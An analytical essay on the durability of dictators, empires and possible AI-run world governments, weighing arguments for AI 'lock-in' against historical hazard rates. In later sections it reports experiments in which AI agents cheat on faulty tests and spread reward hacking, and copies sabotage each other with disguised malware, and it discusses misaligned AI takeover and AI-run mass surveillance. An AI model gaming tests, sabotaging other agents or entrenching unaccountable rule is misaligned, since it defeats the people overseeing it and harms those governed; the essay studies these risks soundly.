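Death, coups, revolutions and invasions are competing risks. If they are independent of each other, the total hazard is their sum:

h(total) = h(death) + h(coup) + h(revolution) + h(invasion) + …

A ruler who cannot die of old age will still eventually lose power for other reasons. How much longer that ruler lasts depends on how likely those other reasons are.

In the interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how much longer dictators would stay in power if they did not age. He fitted a Cox model to a database of political leaders. This kind of model estimates how much a factor such as age multiplies the hazard, without assuming a particular curve for how the hazard changes over time. When he used it to simulate leaders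 who did not age, they stayed in power four years longer, on top of an average that he gave as "something like 12 years or more".

Assuming, for simplicity, that a dictator's risk of losing power is constant, an average tenure of 12 years implies a risk of 1/12, or 8.3 per cent, a year. Without ageing, the average tenure would be 16 years and the risk 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. The difference is 1/48, which is a quarter of 1/12, so ageing accounts for about a quarter of the risk and other causes for the rest. Half of unageing dictators would lose power within about 11 years, and about one in 500 would rule for a century.

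Sandberg's explanation is that few dictators die at home in bed and most fall to "the other scary people they surround themselves with". This fits the figures on coups. But he described the model only briefly, as something he had been playing around with, and does not seem to have published it, so other researchers cannot check which leaders he counted, how he measured authoritarian rule, or how uncertain the four-year figure is. His average is more than twice the 5.2 years that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found for their most autocratic group, so the two samples must differ a lot.

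The economist Bryan Caplan, an earlier guest on the same podcast, had put the chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80 per cent. Stalin had then been dead for 65 years. At the average hazard of 6.25 per cent a year, the chance of lasting another 65 years is under 2 per cent. That is probably too low for Stalin, who had held power for decades and killed most of his rivals. But an 80 per cent chance would require a hazard of about 0.34 per cent a year, which is one-eighteenth of the average and about the rate at which whole states are conquered or collapse.

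Removing natural death would lengthen reigns most where the risk of overthrow is already low, as the European monarchs illustrate. If natural death had ended every reign that overthrow did not, and removing it had changed nothing else, elected kings would have reigned for about 25 years on average instead of 12. Kings under agnatic seniority would have reigned for 16 years instead of 9, and kings under primogeniture for about 135 instead of 22.

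### Rulers too rare to show up in an average

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good, a reader raised Sandberg's result in the comments on *Against immortality*, a post about the risks of very long lives. The post's author found the result only somewhat reassuring, because the danger comes from exceptional dictators, not average ones. The author doubted that the data were rich enough to reveal whether, say, 2 per cent of dictators could keep hold of a country for a thousand years or more.

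Even a group this small would matter a lot. Suppose that 98 out of every 100 unageing dictators last 16 years and the other two last 1,000. The average tenure would be about 36 years, but about 56 per cent of the dictators in power at a random moment would be thousand-year rulers, for the same reason that the visitor in the earlier example found mostly long-lived guilds.

Historical records cannot show which rulers could have held power for a thousand years, because until now even they have died of old age. About 40 of the 310 leaders in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's most autocratic group died in office. If six of those 40, about two per cent of the 310, could have ruled for a thousand years, nothing about how their rule ended would distinguish them from the other 34. Death cuts short the record of the most secure rulers more than anyone else's.

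Two curves with the same average can also differ greatly at long durations. With a constant hazard and a mean of 16 years, about 0.2 per cent of rulers last a century and fewer than one in a trillion trillion last a millennium. With the same mean but an m of 0.5, about 3 per cent last a century and one in 70,000 a millennium. The longest well-documented reign of a sovereign monarch is Louis XIV's 72 years, so both millennium figures are extrapolations to more than ten times that length.

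The 2 per cent remains an illustration, as it was plainly meant to be, and the steady risk of coups counts against it. The most autocratic leaders were irregularly removed at a rate of about 9 per cent a year, and at that rate only about one in 7,000 would last a century. A thousand-year dictator would need some way of controlling the army and the inner circle that no ruler is known to have had for long.

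One commenter objected that gifted opponents of dictatorship would also stop ageing, and that they would greatly outnumber the dictators and die violently less often. The post's author replied that a dictator might persecute exactly those people, and gave China's Cultural Revolution as a possible example. Another commenter asked whether democracies are better at passing power to good successors than dictators are at finding equally bad ones. If they are, death harms dictatorships more than it harms democracies, and removing it would mainly help dictators.

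### Coups against the dying

Adding up separate hazards also assumes that one cause of losing power does not affect another. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that in politics it does, because supporters desert a ruler they expect to die.

Their theory treats loyalty as a calculation about future rewards. Suppose a dictator needs 50 supporters and could draw them from a pool of 1,000. A new ruler might replace any of them, so a supporter who helps a rival take over has only a 5 per cent chance of keeping a place in the long run. An established and healthy dictator has already chosen the people he wants, and they can expect to stay. If p is the chance that the dictator lives to the next period, a loyal supporter's chance of keeping a place is

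p + (1 − p) × 0.05

For a healthy dictator this is close to 100 per cent. If the dictator has an even chance of dying soon, it falls to 52.5 per cent, and loyalty is worth half as much. The theory predicts that soldiers and police will then be slower to fire on crowds. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986, both chronically ill when their supporters let protesters win.

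To test the theory, they looked up the causes of death of leaders who died in office or within ten years of leaving it. Of 1,048 such deaths, 446 were from chronic illnesses such as cancer, which the people around a leader would probably have noticed. Domestic opponents were nearly four times as likely to remove a leader who would die of a chronic illness that year as they were to remove a healthy one. For leaders who would die of other natural causes, which are harder to foresee, the risk was about two and a half times that of healthy leaders.

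Economic growth was higher when a chronically ill leader was close to death, by about two percentage points in the final year. This counts against the simpler explanation that sick leaders lose power because they govern badly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think such leaders spend more to keep their supporters. A harder problem is that they inferred each leader's health from the date of death. Losing office may shorten a sick person's life, through exile, prison or worse medical care, and that would make illness look more politically dangerous than it is. For coups and revolutions alone, the result also falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

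Age had a clearer effect. Being ten years older raised the risk of a coup or revolution by about 60 per cent and the risk of regular removal by about 10 per cent. At that rate, the risk of a coup or revolution would roughly quadruple over thirty years. A ruler who did not age would avoid that increase as well as death, so subtracting only the deaths in office understates the benefit.

In an invented example, a dictator faces a total hazard of 8 per cent a year, with 2 points from natural death, 2 from coups by people who expect that death, and 4 from everything else. Removing natural death alone lengthens the average tenure from 12.5 years to about 17. Removing those coups as well lengthens it to 25. Sandberg's four years may already include some of the gain from removing those coups, because he modelled how age affects the chance of losing power by any route.

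Rivals, however, may put up with a ruler because they expect to outlive him. Kokkonen and Sundell found that monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have lost their thrones to domestic rivals as those succeeded by sons. Part of that gap exists because a usurper is seldom the king's own son, but it fits their view that heirs close to the king's age are less willing to wait because they may die before him. The son of an unageing king would have the same reason not to wait, yet the 135-year reigns calculated above assume that he would wait. An unageing ruler would give supporters more reason to stay loyal and ambitious subordinates more reason to plot. Which effect would be larger cannot be determined from existing records, because everyone around those rulers knew they would eventually die.

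## The argument that AI removes the old causes of collapse

People who think AI rule could last point to more than the fact that an AI system would never grow old. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, reviews the main reasons past governments were unstable and argues that AI could remove all of them. If that is right, the lifespans of empires, republics and dictators are weak evidence about how long an AI government would last.

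They assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They call a feature of the future "locked in" once far fewer outcomes remain likely than before. With AGI, they argue, people could build institutions that faithfully pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

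These claims are mostly about what is feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues only briefly discuss how likely anyone is to do it. They also assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Such an institution could be feasible in their sense even if nearly every attempt to create one failed.

### Four causes and the conditions for removing them

Foreign enemies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also weaken a government without invading it. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan, who thinks Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders. Because it has only recently become technically possible, Finnveden and colleagues treat its absence until now as weak evidence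 about its chances. That is fair, but AI only makes a world government easier to achieve. It doesn't remove the threat from outsiders by itself, since an AI that governed one country among many could still lose a war.

AI systems would not age or die, and copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins. Finnveden and colleagues admit that it is unclear how much this matters. Caplan considered succession by far the largest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, whereas Sandberg's model added only four years to a dictator's time in power. Both could be right, because Sandberg estimated how long rulers kept power and Caplan wrote about how their regimes' ideology changed.

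New technologies can also favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect such shocks to stop once people have invented every major technology, a state called technological maturity. They think a dominant government would be safe even before that, because no invention would give a powerless group enough advantage to overthrow it.

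Internal rebellion can succeed because a ruler's own soldiers and officials desert him, as insiders did in most of the coups discussed earlier, or because rebels defeat the forces that stay loyal. If AI systems that shared the regime's goals did the work of soldiers and officials, the regime would not depend on anyone who might desert. To stop other rebels, it could assign an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could afford this. Renting eight advanced AI chips cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Together, the chips probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, and the price of computing has fallen for decades. Finnveden and colleagues expect that much less surveillance would be enough.

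*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. Such states rely on threats and on active support. Autonomous AI agents respond to neither, so nothing would deter them from breaking the law or undermining the regime. Automation would also leave the state with more redundant and disaffected citizens. This objection is strong if the regime's AI systems have goals of their own, but weaker in the case that Finnveden and colleagues describe, where the systems share the regime's goals.

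The argument depends almost entirely on the institution being dominant and its AI systems being aligned, meaning that they reliably share its goals. Dominance removes the threat from foreign enemies and disruptive inventions, and alignment removes the danger of desertion. Neither condition is certain to hold. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists several possible results of building AGI, including one in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope without much difficulty, and another in which misaligned AI takes over.

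### Keeping a purpose unchanged

An institution that defeats all its enemies can still lose its purpose. To prevent this, Finnveden and colleagues start with digital error correction. The simplest form stores several copies of each piece of data and goes by the majority. Suppose random damage has one chance in 1,000 of changing any single copy between repairs. The majority of three copies will then be wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. More efficient codes achieve this with less storage. The same method protects calculations if several machines run each step and pass on the most common answer. Protecting a calculation of w steps then takes a number of steps proportional to w·log(w), which is manageable even when w is very large.

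Keeping multiple copies works only if errors affect them independently. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy on it, so the institution would also keep copies in many distant places.

Error correction cannot prevent changes that happen while the system is working properly. A governing AI has to learn new facts and new ways of handling problems. If its goals are mixed in with everything else it knows, as people's goals seem to be, learning could shift them. An AI that aims to preserve democracy also needs a concept of democracy, and that concept might change.

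Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose resets. In a hard case, the institution would start up the original version of the AI, give it only the information it needed, and ask for a ruling. In the Forethought essay cited earlier, MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The institution would often reset systems that did routine work to a tested state, and it would place systems that had to keep learning under supervisors that had learned less. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a version for an authoritarian regime, which could save one perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

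A newly started AI judge knows nothing about the case, so whoever briefs it could steer the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and letting them debate the answer. If an argument kept confusing the judges or changing their minds, a cautious institution could ban it. In the extreme case, the institution could halt philosophy and technological progress.

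They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within, but concede that their arguments do not "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. Such stagnation would not satisfy Bentham's Bulldog, who wants AI rulers to keep revising their values.

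### Immortal things that still change

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality brings stability. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are also roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. He does not think immortality would help one power take over the world either, since it is easy to imagine many immortals competing. Bacteria compete, for example, and until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal.

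Hanson adds in *Will World Government Rot?* that some large systems decay with time. As programmers add features to a large program and adapt it to new hardware, they tie its parts together haphazardly, until every further change is hard to make. Reorganising the program helps for a while, but its owners almost always replace it eventually. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way, and the emperor Justinian had to simplify Roman law. Hanson asks whether a world government would decay like this or keep renewing itself, as an industry with many competing firms does.

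Finnveden and colleagues could answer that programs decay because people keep altering them, and that a stored copy does not decay. But a government that went back to its stored copy would have to run a world its founders had not foreseen, or stop the world from changing. Hanson's objection is strongest against an AI government that tries both to adapt and to stay the same.

Hanson's own evidence also shows that decay is different from collapse. He cites Daepp and colleagues, who found that a firm's risk of dying hardly depends on its age, and another study that found that older firms grow more slowly. A world government could likewise decline for centuries without ending, especially if no rival existed to replace it.

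In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this may be the most important century in history, because he has not argued for it thoroughly. He still considers it a real possibility. He agrees that technology could remove many sources of change, including death, natural disasters and rulers' inability to see what is going on. He thinks competition between societies is the source most likely to remain.

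MacAskill gives three ways in which competition between countries might end. The first country to automate research could make several centuries' worth of progress within months and then dominate the others. The major powers could agree to divide up space. Or settlements in space could turn out to be easier to defend than to attack. He adds that countries could sign treaties and have AI systems enforce them. He also notes that defenders' past advantages were temporary, since attackers eventually overcame castles and trenches. There is no historical record from which to calculate the chances of any of these routes.

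### When every copy has the same fault

AI could also bring new hazards, most obviously if it has the wrong goal when the institution is founded. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, but think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and a dominant institution could study them for as long as it liked because it could stop anyone else from using less carefully tested ones. They also warn that if people deploy AGI widely without solving the alignment problem, misaligned AI will probably end up ruling. A register of governments might not record that as an ending, since the AI would stay in power but no longer serve the purpose for which people had trusted it.

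Having many copies does not protect against a fault that every copy shares. Suppose each of eleven copies independently misjudges one case in ten. A majority vote will then be wrong about three times in 10,000. But if one case in a hundred misleads all the copies in the same way, the vote will be wrong at least once in a hundred cases, however many copies vote.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, suggests that copies of an AI system tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic set 30 agents to build a game together, 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They all flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory,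 where agents have different instructions and histories. A government that followed the reset plan would have less of this variety, because it would keep returning its systems to the same tested state. The resets would prevent drift, but they would also make a shared mistake more dangerous.

Identical copies can also fight when they have incompatible orders. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested began sabotaging one another, sometimes with disguised malicious software. Later models handled the conflict better, and 98 per cent of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Each copy had begun by following its instructions, so loyal AI officials might behave much like rebels if their orders conflicted.

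Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about outside threats is cybersecurity. A cyberattack might do far more damage under a single government that controlled everything than in a world with many governments.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Stronger evidence about drift comes from experiments on groups of AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The rules forbade writing code merely to satisfy a test and required agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task properly. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

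When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

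Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached 12 per cent. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better if the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the cheat had been accepted.

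Two of these results matter for the plan to test and reset AI systems. The models' weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training, never changed, so a government that compared its working copies with the stored original would have found them identical. Testing each copy alone would have shown that it seldom cheated. The agents behaved differently because of what they had read.

Resets, however, worked fairly well. When agents moved on to a new problem within the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. A government would find it harder to start afresh because it has to keep laws, precedents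 and case files, which resemble the shared record through which the cheating spread.

The tasks in these experiments were very different from governing. Each was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the agents worked for a few rounds at most. Nobody had built the agents to the standard of loyalty that Finnveden and colleagues have in mind. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The study shows that a group of AI systems can behave much worse than its members do alone, but it cannot be used to estimate a hazard rate for an AI state.

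It can also be hard to tell outside an experiment whether bad behaviour has spread. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which undesired behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. But agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that used it may have been the most inclined to cheat before they found it.

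### Upgrades as successions

An AI government that never died would still have successors if it replaced its AI with a better one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines this problem while asking how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems would never help with certain actions. One solution is for each system to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. But steering the behaviour of one system is already difficult, and steering many generations would presumably be harder. Fixing an AI's behaviour so firmly would also stop people from correcting its goals, an ability many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents.

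Small risks add up over many upgrades. If the government upgraded its AI every ten years and each upgrade had a 99 per cent chance of preserving its purpose, that purpose would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years. For an even chance, the risk in each upgrade would have to be below 0.7 per cent.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new system only slightly more capable than the ones that test it, and having several testers check each of its decisions. An institution could also avoid the problem by never improving its AI. It would then have to stop everyone else from building better systems, which is another reason their argument requires the institution to be dominant.

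### How much of the old risk would have to go

The lifespans of past institutions can at least show how large an improvement AI would have to make. With a constant hazard, an even chance of lasting T years requires a yearly hazard of

λ = ln 2 / T

where ln 2 is about 0.693. For 1,000 years, that is 0.069 per cent a year. Ancient empires, with their mean life of 220 years, had a hazard of about 0.45 per cent, so AI would have to remove about 85 per cent of it. For an even chance of a million years, it would have to remove about 99.985 per cent.

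These figures are illustrative and depend on treating an AI government as a kind of empire. It would resemble an empire because it would rule people by force, but it would also resemble a dictator, because one agent would stay in charge, and a monastery, because it would follow a founding rule. The starting hazard depends on which of these reference classes is chosen. The table also assumes that each group's hazard was constant, although some groups' hazards changed over time.

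| Comparison group | Yearly hazard | Share to remove for an even chance of 1,000 years | Share to remove for an even chance of a million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benedictine abbeys | 0.18% | 62% | 99.96% |
| Ancient empires | 0.45% | 85% | 99.985% |
| Chinese dynasties | 1.0% | 93% | 99.993% |
| Listed companies | 5.8% | 98.8% | 99.999% |
| Leaders of the harshest modern autocracies | 19% | 99.6% | 99.9996% |

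The group of institutions one starts from matters a good deal when estimating whether rule could last 1,000 years, but it hardly matters for a million years, because AI would have to remove almost the entire hazard of collapse whichever group is used.

Removing most of the old causes of collapse would not be enough to make an AI government likely to last 1,000 years. If the four causes that Finnveden and colleagues discuss had each contributed a quarter of the hazard to empires, and AI removed three of them, an AI government would have only a 32 per cent chance of lasting that long. AI could also introduce new hazards, such as a fatal fault shared by every copy of the system. A one-in-1,000 chance of such a fault each year would by itself reduce the chance of lasting 1,000 years to 37 per cent.

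Over a million years, even very rare events matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about one chance in 10,000 of destroying humanity or its prospects this century. That is roughly one in a million a year, and at that rate the chance of lasting a million years is less than even. They argue that an AI civilisation would be tougher than ours. The worst asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions kill mainly by blocking out sunlight, and AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

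MacAskill would also reject the assumption of a constant hazard. He describes a government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years and uses those years to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it is one of his reasons for thinking lasting effects are likely. He expects the variance in how good the future could be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

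For a government to have a chance of escaping collapse for good, each period it is "very likely" to survive must be safer than the one before, as well as longer. If it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, and each is twice as long as the last, it has about a 48 per cent chance of passing 1,000 years and a 17 per cent chance of passing a million, but it will still fail eventually. If the risk of collapse instead starts at 10 per cent and halves with every period, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

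Researchers have mostly found that past states' risk of collapse stayed constant or rose with age. MacAskill's example of persistence is the American constitution, which has preserved liberal values in a recognisable form for more than two centuries. He can cite it because it lasted, and many other constitutions did not. His case depends on what future technology could do, which we cannot learn from past constitutions.

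### A number that history cannot supply

Nobody knows whether AI would remove nearly all of the old hazard or very little of it. One way to allow for both is to give each possibility a probability. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an AI government has a 5 per cent chance of being practically permanent and a 95 per cent chance of being ordinary, with the same mean life as an ancient empire. Its chance of lasting t years is then

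S(t) = 0.05 + 0.95 × exp(−t/220)

At 1,000 years this comes to about 6 per cent. One percentage point comes from the historical record of empires, and the other five come from the assumption.

Watching such a government survive would teach people about it only slowly. After 200 years, every permanent government would still be standing, but so would about 40 per cent of the ordinary ones. The chance that a surviving government was permanent would therefore be

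0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40)

or about 12 per cent. After 50 years it would be about 6 per cent, hardly more than at the start. The next table gives the results for other starting beliefs.

| Belief at the founding that the government is permanent | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Belief after it has survived 200 years | Years of survival needed to make permanence an even bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
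| 1% | 2% | 2% | about 1,010 |
| 5% | 6% | 12% | about 650 |
| 20% | 21% | 38% | about 300 |
| 50% | 51% | 71% | none |

The estimated chance of lasting 1,000 years is almost the same as the probability someone starts with, and history cannot supply that starting probability. No world government has ever existed, and no AI system has governed a state, so there are no successes or failures to count. Finnveden and colleagues put the probability that a trillion-year society is feasible at 20 per cent or more, leaving aside encounters with aliens. They are judging whether anyone could build such a society at all, so anyone using their figure in the table would also have to estimate what share of attempts would succeed.

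Defenders of AI rule can fairly say that the same gap weakens any confident prediction of collapse. If AI removed the causes that ended the empires, the empires' mean lifespan of 220 years would no longer apply. But a founder who promises that AI rule will last needs evidence that AI removes those causes, not just an argument that it could.

### Bad rule could last as well

A high failure rate is a reason to doubt promises of centuries of good AI rule, but it is much less reassuring about bad rule, even if bad governments fail just as often. If bad AI governments failed at the same rate as ancient empires, about 63 per cent would last more than a century and so outlive nearly everyone who was alive when they began. The few permanent ones would also account for a disproportionate share of the time people spent under bad AI rule, like the rare thousand-year dictators in the earlier example.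 If 5 per cent lasted a million years and the rest lasted 220 on average, the permanent ones would account for over 99 per cent of that time.

Good governments may even be easier to bring down than tyrannies. Finnveden and colleagues think the most attractive kind of stable institution would leave room for change through democratic voting or moral reflection. Such a government has to keep those routes open, and its enemies might find ways to use them. A tyranny could close them, and it would have fewer scruples about using the harshest methods to prevent change. Finnveden and colleagues note that frequently resetting AI systems, or testing them in some ways, could be seriously wrong if the systems have interests of their own, but a cruel regime would not care. MacAskill points out that a dictator who could design new people and AI systems might not need surveillance, because he could make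 them all support him.

Hanson has come to worry about bad governments that are good at surviving. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a world government run along present lines probably would not last long. He is more afraid of one that used futarchy, his own proposal for choosing policies by betting markets on whether they will achieve agreed goals. If its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible, such a government might be very good at preventing rivals. The same worry applies to any system that makes government more competent without improving its aims, though Hanson was not writing about AI rule.

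The collapse of one bad government would also leave room for another. Karnofsky argues that a society that has avoided lock-in keeps getting new chances to fall into it, whereas even a few years under a government that wants lock-in could lock the society in indefinitely. Suppose that people set up a new AI government every time one collapsed, and that each had the same 5 per cent chance of being permanent. The chance that one of the first fourteen would be permanent is just over half. Thirteen failures of average length would take about 2,900 years.
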